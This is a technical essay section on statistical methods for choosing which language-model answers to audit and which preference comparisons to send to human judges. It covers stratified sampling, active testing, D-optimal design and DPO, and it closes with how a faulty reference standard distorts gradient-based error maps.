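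The gradient of the loss would reveal the mistake, but computing it requires a label. If the right answer is "no", the loss changes at a rate of 0.99 per unit of score. The auditor doesn't know the right answer before the check. If she uses the model's own answer in its place, the magnitude of the rate is only 0.01, and the item goes near the bottom of her list.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) measures the same problem for confidence scores, using questions about finance. When reviewers could check 20% of the answers, rankings based on the models' outputs caught between 7% and 25% of the confidently wrong ones. A random 20% would catch 20% on average, so some of these rankings were worse than random selection at finding such errors. Classifiers trained on the models' internal representations caught 26% to 40%. None of these methods uses gradients, but a sensitivity score that falls as confidence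 rises would have the same weakness as the output-based rankings.

### What a check is worth

An auditor who only wants to find failures doesn't need accurate probabilities of error. As *Auditing the Judge* (2026) notes, if she can review a fixed number of answers, only their order matters, so doubling every risk score wouldn't change her selection. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that an answer's priority should also depend on how much harm it could do, whether the reviewer can do anything about it and how long the review takes. In its test, ranking by risk alone and by this broader value almost tied on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. The broader ranking did better on another measure, but that result depended on assumptions about which kinds of error reviewers can act on.

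Estimating the model's overall error rate is a different problem, for which sampling theory gives exact results. Suppose a sensitivity score divides 1,000 answers into a group of 900, of which 5% (45) are wrong, and a group of 100, of which 50% (50) are wrong. The true error rate is therefore 9.5%. The auditor can label only 100 answers.

If she draws them uniformly at random, the variance of her estimate is $0.095 \times 0.905 / 100$, or about 0.00086. Her typical error is the square root of this, 2.9 percentage points.

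With *stratified sampling*, she fixes in advance how many labels each group gets, draws at random within each group, and combines the two error rates according to the groups' shares of the pool. The variance is then

$$\sum_h \frac{W_h^2\, \sigma_h^2}{m_h}$$

where $W_h$ is the group's share of the pool, $m_h$ is its number of labels, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the loss within the group. For right-or-wrong marks with an error rate of $p_h$, $\sigma_h = \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$. That is 0.218 for the large group and 0.5 for the small one.

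Splitting the labels 90/10, like the pool itself, lowers the variance to 0.00068. A uniform draw might include 5 answers from the small group or 15, and fixing the split removes that variation. *Neyman allocation* lowers the variance further by giving each group labels in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. These products are 196 for the large group and 50 for the small one, so the best split is about 80/20.

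| Labels in large / small group | Errors found, on average | Variance of the estimate | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw | 9.5 | 0.00086 | 2.9 |
| 90 / 10 | 9.5 | 0.00068 | 2.6 |
| 80 / 20 (Neyman) | 14 | 0.00061 | 2.5 |
| 50 / 50 | 27.5 | 0.00082 | 2.9 |
| 20 / 80 | 41 | 0.00196 | 4.4 |
| 0 / 100 | 50 | no estimate | – |

(These variances ignore the fact that she never draws the same answer twice. Taking this into account makes them slightly smaller but doesn't change the order.)

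If she uses all 100 labels on the small group, she finds all 50 of its errors but learns nothing about the other 900 answers, so the model's overall error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. The Neyman split reduces the variance by 30% compared with a uniform draw, so she could match the precision of 100 uniform labels with about 70. This reduction in labels is useful but modest, given that the score finds a group with ten times the error rate of the rest.

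When the goal is to estimate the error rate, labels are most informative in groups where the auditor can't predict whether an answer is wrong, and these aren't necessarily the groups with the most errors. A group with 95% errors has the same standard deviation as one with 5% errors, so it needs no more labels per item. If the auditor already knew that every answer in a group was wrong, she wouldn't need to label any of them.

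The auditor doesn't know the error rates in advance, so grouping items by sensitivity score may not help. Suppose the score is unrelated to error and both groups have an error rate of 9.5%. Giving 80 labels to the large group and 20 to the sensitive group produces a variance of 0.00091, only 6% higher than a uniform draw. Reversing the split raises the variance to 0.0035, about four times that of a uniform draw. A moderate preference for sensitive items therefore does little harm when the score is useless, but a strong one can make the estimate much less precise. The moderate preference also leaves most labels in the large group, where the confident errors are likely to be.

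### Weighting by the chance of selection

The auditor could also give each item its own chance of selection and correct for this afterwards with *inverse-probability weighting*. If $\pi_i$ is the chance that item $i$ enters the sample $S$ and $\ell_i$ is its loss, the estimate of the average loss over $N$ items is

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \in S} \frac{\ell_i}{\pi_i}$$

With the 80/20 split, she checks 80 of the 900 answers in the large group and 20 of the 100 in the small group. Each checked answer therefore counts 11.25 times in the large group and 5 times in the small one. If she finds the expected 4 and 10 errors, the estimated error rate is (4 × 11.25 + 10 × 5)/1,000, or 9.5%. Without the weights, she would report 14%. The weighted estimate is right on average because each checked answer is weighted by the inverse of its chance of being checked.

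Weighting can estimate the total loss exactly from a single label if each item's chance of selection is proportional to its loss. Suppose two items have losses of 1 and 3, and the auditor draws one of them, with chances of 1/4 and 3/4. Dividing the loss by the chance gives 4 for either item, which is the total loss. But the auditor doesn't know the losses before she chooses the chances. If a wrong answer in a pool of 1,000 has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection and she draws it, it adds 100 percentage points to the estimated error rate. Confident errors are the most likely to cause this.

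### Active testing on language models

*Active testing* means choosing which test items to label to estimate a model's average error with few labels. Berrada and colleagues made it practical for language models. They select items using a second model, the *surrogate*, which learns the task from a few labelled examples in its prompt, and they don't retrain it as new labels arrive. They weight each labelled item by the inverse of its selection probability, with an adjustment because each item can be drawn only once.

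On four text-classification tasks with two sizes of Llama 2, estimation error was typically 32% lower than with uniform sampling (the median over all settings and budgets of up to 400 labels). A surrogate with 7 billion weights worked well for a model ten times its size. Selection still worked when it used the surrogate's predictions in place of the large model's, so the large model had to run only on the selected items. The method failed in one setting, a failure traced to wrong labels in the dataset.

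An auditor normally runs an audit only once, so she can't see how much her estimate would vary between samples. Berrada and colleagues propose resampling the weighted losses to estimate that variation from a single run. Their approximate 95% intervals contained the true value 88% of the time, so they are useful but somewhat overconfident.

Classification is an easy case because the model chooses from a few fixed labels. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to extend the approach to models that write out their answers. They kept the weights but measured the surrogate's uncertainty over all the tokens of an answer instead of one. This did not beat uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks. They then tried semantic entropy, which ignores differences in wording, and it failed too. Their explanation is that the surrogate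 is often confident about items that are hard for the tested model. These items get a low chance of selection and a very large weight, as in the example above.

They then dropped individual weights and used stratified sampling. The surrogate answers each question ten times. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one group, and the rest go into four groups by semantic entropy. The number of labels for each group follows a version of Neyman's rule:

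$$m_h \propto N_h \left( \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)} + 0.75 \right)$$

Here $N_h$ is the size of the group and $p_h$ is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. We use $p_h$ in place of the tested model's share of right answers, which is still unknown. Because the square root can't exceed 0.5 and the constant is 0.75, no group can get more than 1.67 times as many labels per item as another, apart from rounding. The method therefore gives uncertain items only a moderate preference, which seems wise given the two-group example.

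With 70 labels, this method cut the squared error of the estimate by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling. On average, it reached the same precision with 23% fewer labels. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it needed 22 labels instead of 30. On one benchmark analyzed more closely, splitting the labels in proportion to group size reduced the squared error by about 9%, the researchers' rule reduced it by 16%, and an ideal Neyman split, which requires knowing all the answers, reduced it by 17%. With 100 labels, the researchers' rule appears to beat the ideal split by five points. This must be mostly chance, so differences of a few points in these results mean little.

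In *Generative Active Testing*, Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026) got a weighted method to work on multiple-choice questions. They turned each question into a true-or-false statement about the option the model ranked second, then used the model's uncertainty about that statement to choose questions. Across three datasets, their best rule had an estimation error about 40% lower than random sampling. Simply favouring questions on which the model was uncertain almost doubled the error, which they attribute to the model's confident mistakes.

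I would treat the 40% with caution, though the contrast with plain uncertainty is informative.

 

Seven of the nine selection rules that Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried did worse than random sampling overall, and picking the best of nine after seeing the results exaggerates its advantage. They also write that the winning rule gives less weight to deceptively confident predictions, but the printed formula gives confident predictions more weight. An evenly split prediction scores 0.69, while one that is 99% certain scores 2.31. If the researchers used the formula as printed, the rule may have worked because it sampled more of the confident answers, which selecting by uncertainty alone rarely does.

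All these methods use signs of uncertainty or disagreement, not gradients. *AcTracer* (2024) also relies partly on such signs, and it chooses each new item based on the labels collected so far. Liu and colleagues object that it needs access to the model's internal representations and that its estimates are not provably right on average. The results show that careful selection can reduce the number of labels needed by perhaps a quarter, but they don't show that a sensitivity map would select items well.

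### Access and cost

Researchers do not appear to have published a study that uses gradients to choose whole language-model answers for people to audit and compares the results with a random sample. Kamat and colleagues predict which answers are wrong but don't run an audit with a fixed budget. Wen and colleagues come closer with a simulated inspection, in which GPT-5.6, rather than a person, checked the flagged sentences and the original model revised its answer. When GPT-5.6 checked a tenth of the sentences, Llama's accuracy on 100 precalculus problems rose to 51%, compared with 43% when the sentences were chosen by token probability.

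A rough calculation suggests that a gradient-guided audit might have 27% lower variance than uniform sampling, which is about as good as the best result of Liu and colleagues. The calculation assumes a pool with 5% errors and the earlier classifier, which classifies 76% of answers correctly. Neyman's rule would then split the labels about evenly between flagged and unflagged answers. However, the classifier first needs labelled examples of right and wrong answers, and the auditor could have used those labels for the audit itself.

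The methods also differ in what the auditor needs to have:

| Method | Access to the tested model | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| Kamat and colleagues (gradient direction) | Weights, plus labelled answers | 50% to 100% more time per question |
| Wen and colleagues (gradient shift of embeddings) | Weights | 0.28 seconds on a 12.8-second answer, and about 3 GB of memory |
| Semantic entropy of the tested model | Answers only | Ten answers per question |
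| Berrada and colleagues | Output probabilities | One surrogate prediction per item |
| Liu and colleagues | Answers to the selected items only | Ten surrogate answers per item |

The main obstacle to using gradients on a single answer is therefore access to the model, not computing time. Outsiders can't compute gradients for most commercial models, but they can run a small open model as a surrogate.

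Gradients take a lot of computing time when the auditor needs them for a large training set. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) looked for mistakes in the human labels of 160,800 pairs of answers without using gradients. It placed one labelled example in the prompt before another and measured how much the first changed the probability of the second one's label. This took 9.7 hours of GPU time, against 100.5 for TracIn, which uses gradients. In a related test on rated answers, a language model confirmed contradictory ratings in 18 of 70 flagged pairs, compared with 4 of 70 random ones. This is a fair comparison, since the same number of pairs was checked in each group, and it favours targeted checking. However, the targets were labels rather than model outputs, and no person confirmed the mistakes.

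### Targeted weather observations

Meteorologists have more experience using sensitivity to decide where to collect data. A *targeted observation* is an extra measurement of the current weather in a place where it is likely to improve a particular forecast. Zhu and Navon's advice to take more moisture measurements near the Bay of Bengal was a call for such observations. Since the 1990s, weather services have also sent aircraft to release instruments in areas they identify as important using their models, which is the closest thing to a field test of the auditor's plan.

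Forecasters can measure how much such a flight helped by rerunning the forecast without the extra readings. But extra readings may reduce the error wherever they come from, so showing that the map was useful also requires a comparison with the same number of readings from places it rated as unimportant.

Sensitivity alone is also a poor guide to where to measure. In the model $f = 3a + 0.5b$, the output is six times as sensitive to $a$ as to $b$. Suppose forecasters know $a$ to within 0.01 but $b$ only to within 1. The uncertainty in $a$ can change the output by 0.03, and the uncertainty in $b$ can change it by 0.5, so the forecasters should measure $b$.

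*Forecast-Ensemble-Based Active Binary-Threshold Query Design for Interval Data Assimilation* (Hashimoto, Hashimoto and Kuroki, 2026) describes a method for choosing observations using an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly. The method avoids places where the forecasts already agree or where an earlier observation has supplied much the same information. Each observation answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether floodwater has passed a mark on a bridge pier. The most informative mark is roughly the one that the water passes in half of the forecasts. In simulations with two simplified models, choosing the place and the threshold together worked better than fixing them or choosing them separately. But the method uses the spread of the ensemble instead of gradients, so these results don't establish how much a sensitivity map would improve a real observing campaign.

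Even if extra weather readings greatly improved forecasts in the field, the benefit would only partly carry over to language models. An extra reading corrects the forecast's starting state and so improves the forecast, while an audit label only shows whether an answer was wrong. In both cases, a sensitive item is worth checking only if the result is still uncertain.

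## Choosing which answers people should judge

People use audit labels to measure how good a model is, but comparisons between two answers usually go into training, so a comparison's value depends on how much it improves the model. Language models can produce candidate answers cheaply, but careful human judgement is expensive, so developers would like to pay only for the comparisons that improve the model most. Gradients are better suited to choosing these comparisons than to choosing audit items. An auditor has to guess the missing reference value before she can compute a gradient of the loss, whereas a comparison has only two possible labels, and the gradients for both lie along the same line.

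### What one judgement changes

Recall that the Bradley–Terry model turns the gap between a reward model's scores for two answers, $r_1 - r_2$, into the probability $p$ that a person prefers the first. The loss is then $-\log p$ or $-\log(1-p)$, depending on the person's choice. Both depend on the weights only through the gap, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla L = \begin{cases} -(1-p)\, g & \text{if the person picks the first answer} \\ \;\;\, p\, g & \text{if the person picks the second} \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } g = \nabla r_1 - \nabla r_2$$

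Developers can compute $g$ before anyone has judged the pair. The judgement determines the sign of the weight update and which of two sizes it has. If the first answer scores one point higher, $p$ is 73%. Choosing the first answer multiplies $g$ by 0.27 and choosing the second multiplies it by 0.73, so a surprising judgement moves the weights more.

Suppose that a share $q$ of people would pick the first answer. The average gradient over everyone's judgements is $-q(1-p)g + (1-q)pg = -(q-p)g$. Training therefore moves the weights, on average, until the predicted share $p$ matches $q$. If people split evenly and the model already predicts 50%, each judgement still moves the weights, but these changes cancel out on average.

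Many reward models have a linear last layer, which multiplies a list of features $\phi$ by a list of weights $\eta$ and adds up the results. For those last weights, the direction is simply the difference between the two answers' features:

$$g = \phi(x, y_1) - \phi(x, y_2)$$

With the features held fixed, fitting the reward model becomes logistic regression on these differences, as Liu and colleagues explain in their survey of learning from human feedback. The list has 4,096 entries for a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights. It doesn't depend on $\eta$, so it only needs to be computed once for the whole project. Any feature with the same value for both answers cancels, including one that records only the topic of the prompt.

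*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It treats the language model as its own reward model. An answer's implicit score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become than it was under a fixed earlier version, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. (A further term depends only on the prompt and cancels.) With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

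$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The reference model's weights don't change, so its terms vanish from the direction and survive only in $p$, the probability that the formula assigns to the person's choice:

$$\nabla L = -\beta\,(1-p)\,\big( \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big)$$

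Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the preferred answer's log-probability by 6 and lowered the rejected answer's by 4. The implicit gap is 0.1 × (6 + 4) = 1, $p$ is again 73%, and the step is 0.027 times the difference between the two log-probability gradients. At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so $p$ is 50% for every pair, regardless of the answers' quality.

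### How much a pair can teach

A long gradient means that a judgement would move the weights a lot. It doesn't mean that the judgement would tell developers something new, because earlier comparisons may have settled the same question already. Statisticians keep track of this with an *information matrix* $M$. Each comparison adds

$$p(1-p)\, g g^{\mathsf T}$$

to it, which is the average of the squared gradient over the two possible judgements if the model's $p$ is right. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest, at 0.25, when the outcome is a coin toss. The quantity $g^{\mathsf T} M^{-1} g$ is then roughly the squared uncertainty in the model's predicted gap for a pair. It is large when $g$ points in a direction that past comparisons say little about.

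*D-optimal design* chooses the comparisons that make the determinant of $M$ as large as possible. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) applies it to human comparisons, and *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) extends optimal designs to people who rank longer lists of answers. The determinant is useful because the region of plausible weights, an ellipse or its equivalent in more dimensions, shrinks in volume as the square root of the determinant grows. Adding one comparison changes it by a simple rule:

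$$\det\!\big(M + p(1-p)\,gg^{\mathsf T}\big) = \det(M)\,\big(1 + p(1-p)\; g^{\mathsf T} M^{-1} g\big)$$

So if developers pick one pair at a time, the best next pair is the one for which unpredictability, $p(1-p)$, times uncertainty about the gap is largest.

Suppose a reward model has two features, detail and politeness. In pairs A and B, which come from different prompts, one answer is much more detailed than the other, so both pairs have $g = (6, 0)$. In pair C, one answer is more polite, so $g = (0, 4)$. Existing knowledge is equally weak in both directions ($M$ is the identity matrix), and the model gives each answer in all three pairs a 50% chance of being preferred. The budget allows two judgements.

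| Pairs judged | Diagonal of $M$ | Determinant | Typical error, detail weight | Typical error, politeness weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 19, 1 | 19 | 0.23 | 1 |
| A and C | 10, 5 | 50 | 0.32 | 0.45 |

Ranking by gradient length selects A and B, so the developers learn nothing about politeness. D-optimal design also selects A first. But once somebody has judged A, the squared uncertainty for B falls from 36 to 3.6, while the squared uncertainty for C stays at 16, so the design selects C next.

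If the model is already 99% sure of the outcome for C, that comparison adds only 0.16 to the matrix instead of 4, and B becomes the better second choice. Using the model's confidence to choose pairs is risky early on, because a 99% prediction corresponds to a gap of 4.6, and with so little data the typical error in that gap is 4. We would skip a pair that the model may well have the wrong way round, much as an auditor who ranks by sensitivity misses confident errors.

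### ActiveDPO

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the gradients of the language model itself. In each round the current model writes three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gives 3,000 pairs. The method selects the pair with the largest $g^{\mathsf T} V^{-1} g$, where $V$ adds up $gg^{\mathsf T}$ over the pairs selected so far. It then updates $V$ and repeats until it has 50 pairs. A judge labels them, DPO trains the model on the labels, and the next round begins. To keep the calculation manageable, the method uses gradients for a small set of added weights (1% to 2% of the total) and compresses them to 8,192 numbers by random projection. Its $V$ leaves out the factor $p(1-p)$, so the rule doesn't favour pairs with $p$ near 1/2 and selects only for gradients that differ from those of the pairs already chosen.

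The tests used Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B to summarise Reddit posts and answer questions at length. Lin and colleagues report higher average rewards than random choice for every combination of model and task, though in one of them the difference had nearly disappeared by the last round. They expect the advantage to shrink with larger models and noisier data.

A reward model trained on human comparisons, rather than people, labeled the new answers. The main measure of success was the average score that the same reward model gave to answers on 100 prompts. A method that learned the reward model's quirks faster would therefore look better on this test, whether or not people liked its answers more.

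It is also hard to say how much of the gain comes from gradients. APO, one of the two competing methods, would be the natural comparison because it uses a similar uncertainty rule with features from a separate reward model instead of gradients. But Lin and colleagues ran APO in its original form, which doesn't generate fresh answers as the model improves, so ActiveDPO's lead could come from generating them. The other method, APLP, picks pairs with large gaps in implicit reward. It did well on Gemma but worse than random selection on Llama-2.

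Lin and colleagues scale every gradient to length 1 before they compare answers, because gradient size varies with answer length. Scaling clearly helped on the long questions and barely mattered on the summaries. Their accounts of how size varies contradict each other. In one passage they say long answers have smaller gradients, so the unscaled rule would favour short answers, and in another they say long answers have larger gradients, so it would favour long ones. Either way, the distance between two scaled gradients depends only on the angle between them, so the method no longer uses gradient size.

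### Pairs close to a tie

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that D-optimal design reduces uncertainty where it no longer matters. Suppose the model estimates the gap for one pair of answers at 5, give or take 3, and for another at 0.2, give or take 1. The first gap is less certain, but the first answer in that pair is almost surely better. In the second pair, either answer could be the one people prefer. Zhao and Jun subtract the size of the estimated gap from its uncertainty and pick the pair with the highest result. The first pair scores 3 − 5 = −2 and the second 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so they would ask about the second.

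In theory, their rule can need far fewer judgements than one based only on uncertainty. In their example, every pair tests a separate direction, and all the true gaps are 1 except one, which is smaller. With 100 directions and a smallest gap of 0.1, the uncertainty rule needs on the order of 10,000 judgements to get every preference the right way round, while theirs needs about 200 (leaving out constants and logarithms). The uncertainty rule needs more because it spreads its questions almost evenly across the directions, although only one is hard.

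Their main experiment is the best evidence here on human judgements, because it used recorded human choices from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers. They took features from a frozen Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights and trained only a linear last layer, so the difference between two answers' features gives the exact gradient direction. They requested labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, models trained on pairs chosen by their rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than models trained on pairs chosen at random or by four other methods. D-optimal design did well early and then levelled off. Picking the pairs with the smallest estimated gaps, which ignores direction, started slowly and ended up close to their rule. This suggests that new directions matter most when labels are scarce, and that close calls matter more once the model can roughly predict people's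 preferences.

Zhao and Jun say the levelling off occurs because D-optimal design ignores the labels it collects. But their formula for the design uses the labels through the current estimate of $p$, so this explanation is at best incomplete.

Each reward model also picked the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the picks. The paper's rule beat all five alternatives, but its lead over D-optimal design was smaller than its lead over most of the others, and some of the differences were within the margin of error.

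I'm less sure that close calls are worth paying people to judge. If the true gap is 0.1, about 52.5% of people prefer the better answer, and it takes about 400 judgements of that pair alone to reduce the typical error in the observed share to 2.5 percentage points. A linear model can also use evidence from similar pairs, which helps. Ranking such a pair wrongly does little harm, since people hardly care which answer they receive, although the theoretical result counts it as a full mistake.

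### Large gaps in quality

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion for fine-tuning. They collected answers from 30 open models to about 60,000 prompts and selected one pair of answers per prompt. A group of small networks on top of a frozen language model estimated each answer's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate. A large language model scored each answer for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. None of the selection rules uses gradients.

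They then used each resulting dataset to train the same 8-billion-weight model with DPO, and separately to train a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the untrained starting point, first in the language model's average over four benchmarks and then in the reward model's score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the first measure and 0.02 in the second as noise.

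| Rule | Pair it selects | Answers judged per prompt | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | Most uncertain comparison | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | Two answers that may be the best | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| DRTS | One likely best, one likely worst | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible gap | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
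| MaxMin | Best and worst after judging all | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | Always the same large and small model | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Training on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB produced a better language model than training on 60,000 random ones. The reward model needed about 40,000 comparisons to match one trained on the full original dataset. More than half of DRTS's lead over random choice in the language model's average score comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, which also uses a language model as judge.

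MaxMin and DeltaQwen use no uncertainty estimates and still score far above random selection for the language model, so most of that gain must come from the gap in quality between the answers. InfoMax, which uses only uncertainty, produced a worse language model than random selection did. For the reward model, it did slightly better than random, but the difference was just within the noise.

The average gradient $-(q-p)g$ explains most of this apparent conflict with the information matrix, in which a comparison with a predictable outcome teaches little. DPO starts with $p$ at 50% for every pair. If two strong answers would split the judges evenly, $q - p$ is zero and the gradients cancel on average, but if 95% of judges would prefer the same answer, $q - p$ is 0.45. A separate reward model may already predict that outcome confidently, but the language model has not learned it yet. The preferred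 answers also often came from better models than the one being trained, so part of the benefit may come from training on good examples.

The advantage also depends on the training method. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random choice did remarkably well once the dataset was large, although DRTS and DeltaUCB reached their best results with far fewer comparisons. These methods also reduce only the number of judgements needed. Answers still had to be generated from all 30 models, and for these experiments they were all judged in advance too.

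### When random choice does as well

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested active selection on recorded human comparisons of summaries. They trained a reward model with 417 million weights on 4,096 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000, each time selecting the most promising of 16 random candidates. One of their three selection rules picked the pair with the least certain prediction, and the other two used an ensemble of reward models. None did significantly better than random selection over five training runs.

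Gleave and Irving suspect that the first rule failed because it selected pairs on which people are inconsistent. Some predictions are uncertain because the model lacks data, and others because the two summaries are about equally good. More labels reduce only the first kind of uncertainty. The ensemble should have separated the two, since its members disagree only where data are lacking, but they all started from the same pretrained model and remained too similar. In a test where the true probabilities were known, the rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error never exceeded 0.36.

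*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule for choosing DPO training pairs on four models with up to 7 billion weights, using answers that the models wrote during training. The rule chose the prompts on which a model's answers were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest implicit reward gap. The judges were all AI models, from a small reward model to the GPT-5 family. Compared with random choice, the rule gave no consistent advantage in how often judges preferred the trained model's answers, and each round took about 20 times as long.

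Active selection did help in one case where training was unstable. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to be harmless using randomly chosen pairs, some runs collapsed, and accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 10 to 12 points on average. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. But the random runs varied by more than that average drop, so a few bad runs account for the drop.

This study and *ActiveUltraFeedback* both favour pairs with large gaps, but they measure the gaps differently, and only *ActiveUltraFeedback* found a benefit. Oh and colleagues calculate the gap from the language model being trained. At the start it is zero for every pair, so the rule can't distinguish between them, and later a large gap mostly marks pairs that the model already ranks correctly. If $p$ is 95% and the judge agrees, the gradient is only a twentieth of its maximum size. Lin and colleagues explain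 the poor later results of APLP, a closely related rule, in the same way. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a separate reward model estimates the gaps, and the answers come from 30 models, so they differ in quality far more than several answers from one model do. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own fresh answers are all similarly useful to train on, which would leave little for any rule to gain. They didn't test a gradient rule or any rule that selects for variety, so their result doesn't directly contradict ActiveDPO.

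Random choice does fail when the unlabelled items harm training. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths and logic problems, using each model's own majority answer wherever they had no true one. Wrong majority answers reinforced themselves until training collapsed. Adding true answers for randomly chosen problems didn't prevent this, but adding them for the problems where they would most change the rewards did. That rule requires knowing the true answers in advance, so the practical version predicts where they would matter. With true answers for 20% of problems, it beat training without any. It also discards problems that look unreliable, which probably accounts for part of the gain. The labels here are exact, and they correct errors that would otherwise spread, so this is a much easier case for active selection than asking people which of two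 decent answers they prefer.

### Coverage of topics and people

Any rule that concentrates judgements in some places takes them away from others. Zhao and Jun demonstrate this in a simulation with 60 easy pairs, which point in many directions, and 40 hard ones, which all test the same direction. A rule that chose the pair with the smallest estimated gap used most of the judgements on the hard pairs. Its estimates for many easy pairs stayed imprecise, and it did much worse than every other method, including random choice.

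D-optimal design protects against this only in directions that the gradients can represent. With a linear last layer, features that depend only on the prompt cancel when two answers to it are compared. If a medical question and a cooking question each have one long and one short answer, the two pairs may have nearly the same feature difference. The method will then treat the second pair as redundant, even though people may want a detailed answer to one question and a brief answer to the other.

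An unbalanced selection of comparisons can train a reward model to score the wrong answers higher. Suppose a reward model scores answers only by their length. On 900 of 1,000 prompts, 70% of people prefer the longer answer, and on the other 100, 70% prefer the shorter one. In a random sample, people choose the longer answer 66% of the time. If a targeted sample takes 80% of its pairs from the smaller group, they choose it 38% of the time, and the reward model learns to score shorter answers higher on every prompt. Weighting each comparison by the inverse of its chance of selection restores the balance but makes training noisier. The reward model then scores longer answers higher on every prompt, including the 100 where most people prefer shorter ones. Fixing that requires a reward model that can distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

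Melikidze and colleagues avoid most of the topic problem by taking one pair from every prompt, so selection can't drop a subject. Selection can still narrow the range of answers. DeltaQwen always compares answers from the same two models, and the reward model trained on its pairs scored far below the one trained on random pairs, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity. Lin and colleagues keep only 50 of 3,000 pairs in each round, so their selection can drop subjects. Their rule also tailors the data to one model. When they gave two versions of Gemma different earlier training, the preference data that worked best for one worked worst for the other, so a selected dataset may leave gaps when developers reuse it for a new model.

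None of these experiments measures whose preferences the selected comparisons represent, and those that use models as judges can't. If 50 of 1,000 prompts come from a small group of users and developers pick 50 at random, they will pick two or three of the group's prompts on average, with about a 7% chance of picking none. Targeted selection could pick more of the group's prompts if the model is unsure about them, or fewer if the model is confidently wrong about them. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* selects the annotator along with the conversation, and such a rule could send most questions to the few people whose answers are most predictable. A simple safeguard is to reserve a minimum number of judgements for each topic and each group of users and annotators, and use gradients only to choose the pairs within each quota. This is somewhat less efficient,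 but developers can then check each group's results separately.

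## How a wrong reference standard distorts the map

An error map compares the model's outputs with a reference standard, so a mistake in the reference enters the map as if the model had made it. For squared error, the size of the distortion is easy to derive. Let $t$ be the true values and $t + e$ the reference values, so that $e$ lists the mistakes in the reference. If $r = f - t$ is the model's real error, the measured residual is

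$$f - (t + e) = r - e$$

The map is the transposed Jacobian times the residual, which gives

$$J^{\mathsf T}(r - e) = J^{\mathsf T} r - J^{\mathsf T} e$$

A perfect reference would give only $J^{\mathsf T} r$. The other term, $-J^{\mathsf T} e$, is false.

Suppose a model has two inputs and two outputs. The first output rises by 1 for each unit increase in the first input, and the second output rises by 2 for each unit increase in the second input. The first output is 0.5 too high and the second is 0.1 too high. The reference is correct for the first output but 0.4 too low for the second.

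| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| True residual | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Mistake in the reference | 0 | −0.4 |
| Measured residual | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct map | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Measured map | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The true loss is 2.5 times as sensitive to the first input as to the second, but the measured map makes the second look twice as important. Suppose a forecaster trusts the map and lowers the second input by 0.25. The second output falls by 0.5 and matches the faulty reference. The measured loss halves, from 0.25 to 0.125, while the true loss rises from 0.13 to 0.205. Rerunning the model after a change is a good test of whether a gradient describes the model, but it can't reveal this problem because the rerun is compared with the same faulty reference.

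The false term can also appear far from the mistake that caused it. Suppose the recorded temperature for Ireland is too low on the day a three-day forecast is scored. The forecast for Ireland depends on the weather further west three days earlier, so the false sensitivity would appear over the Atlantic. Someone who looked for a faulty instrument there would find nothing wrong.

Maps based on absolute error use only the signs of the residuals, so a mistake in the reference has no effect unless it reverses a sign. In the example, the mistake leaves both measured residuals positive, so the absolute-error map stays (1, 2). But if the reference for the second output were 0.2 too high, that output's residual would change from 0.1 to −0.1 and its entry in the map from 2 to −2. Such reversals become more likely as models improve, because a smaller mistake can then outweigh the model's real error.

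### Averaging over many forecasts

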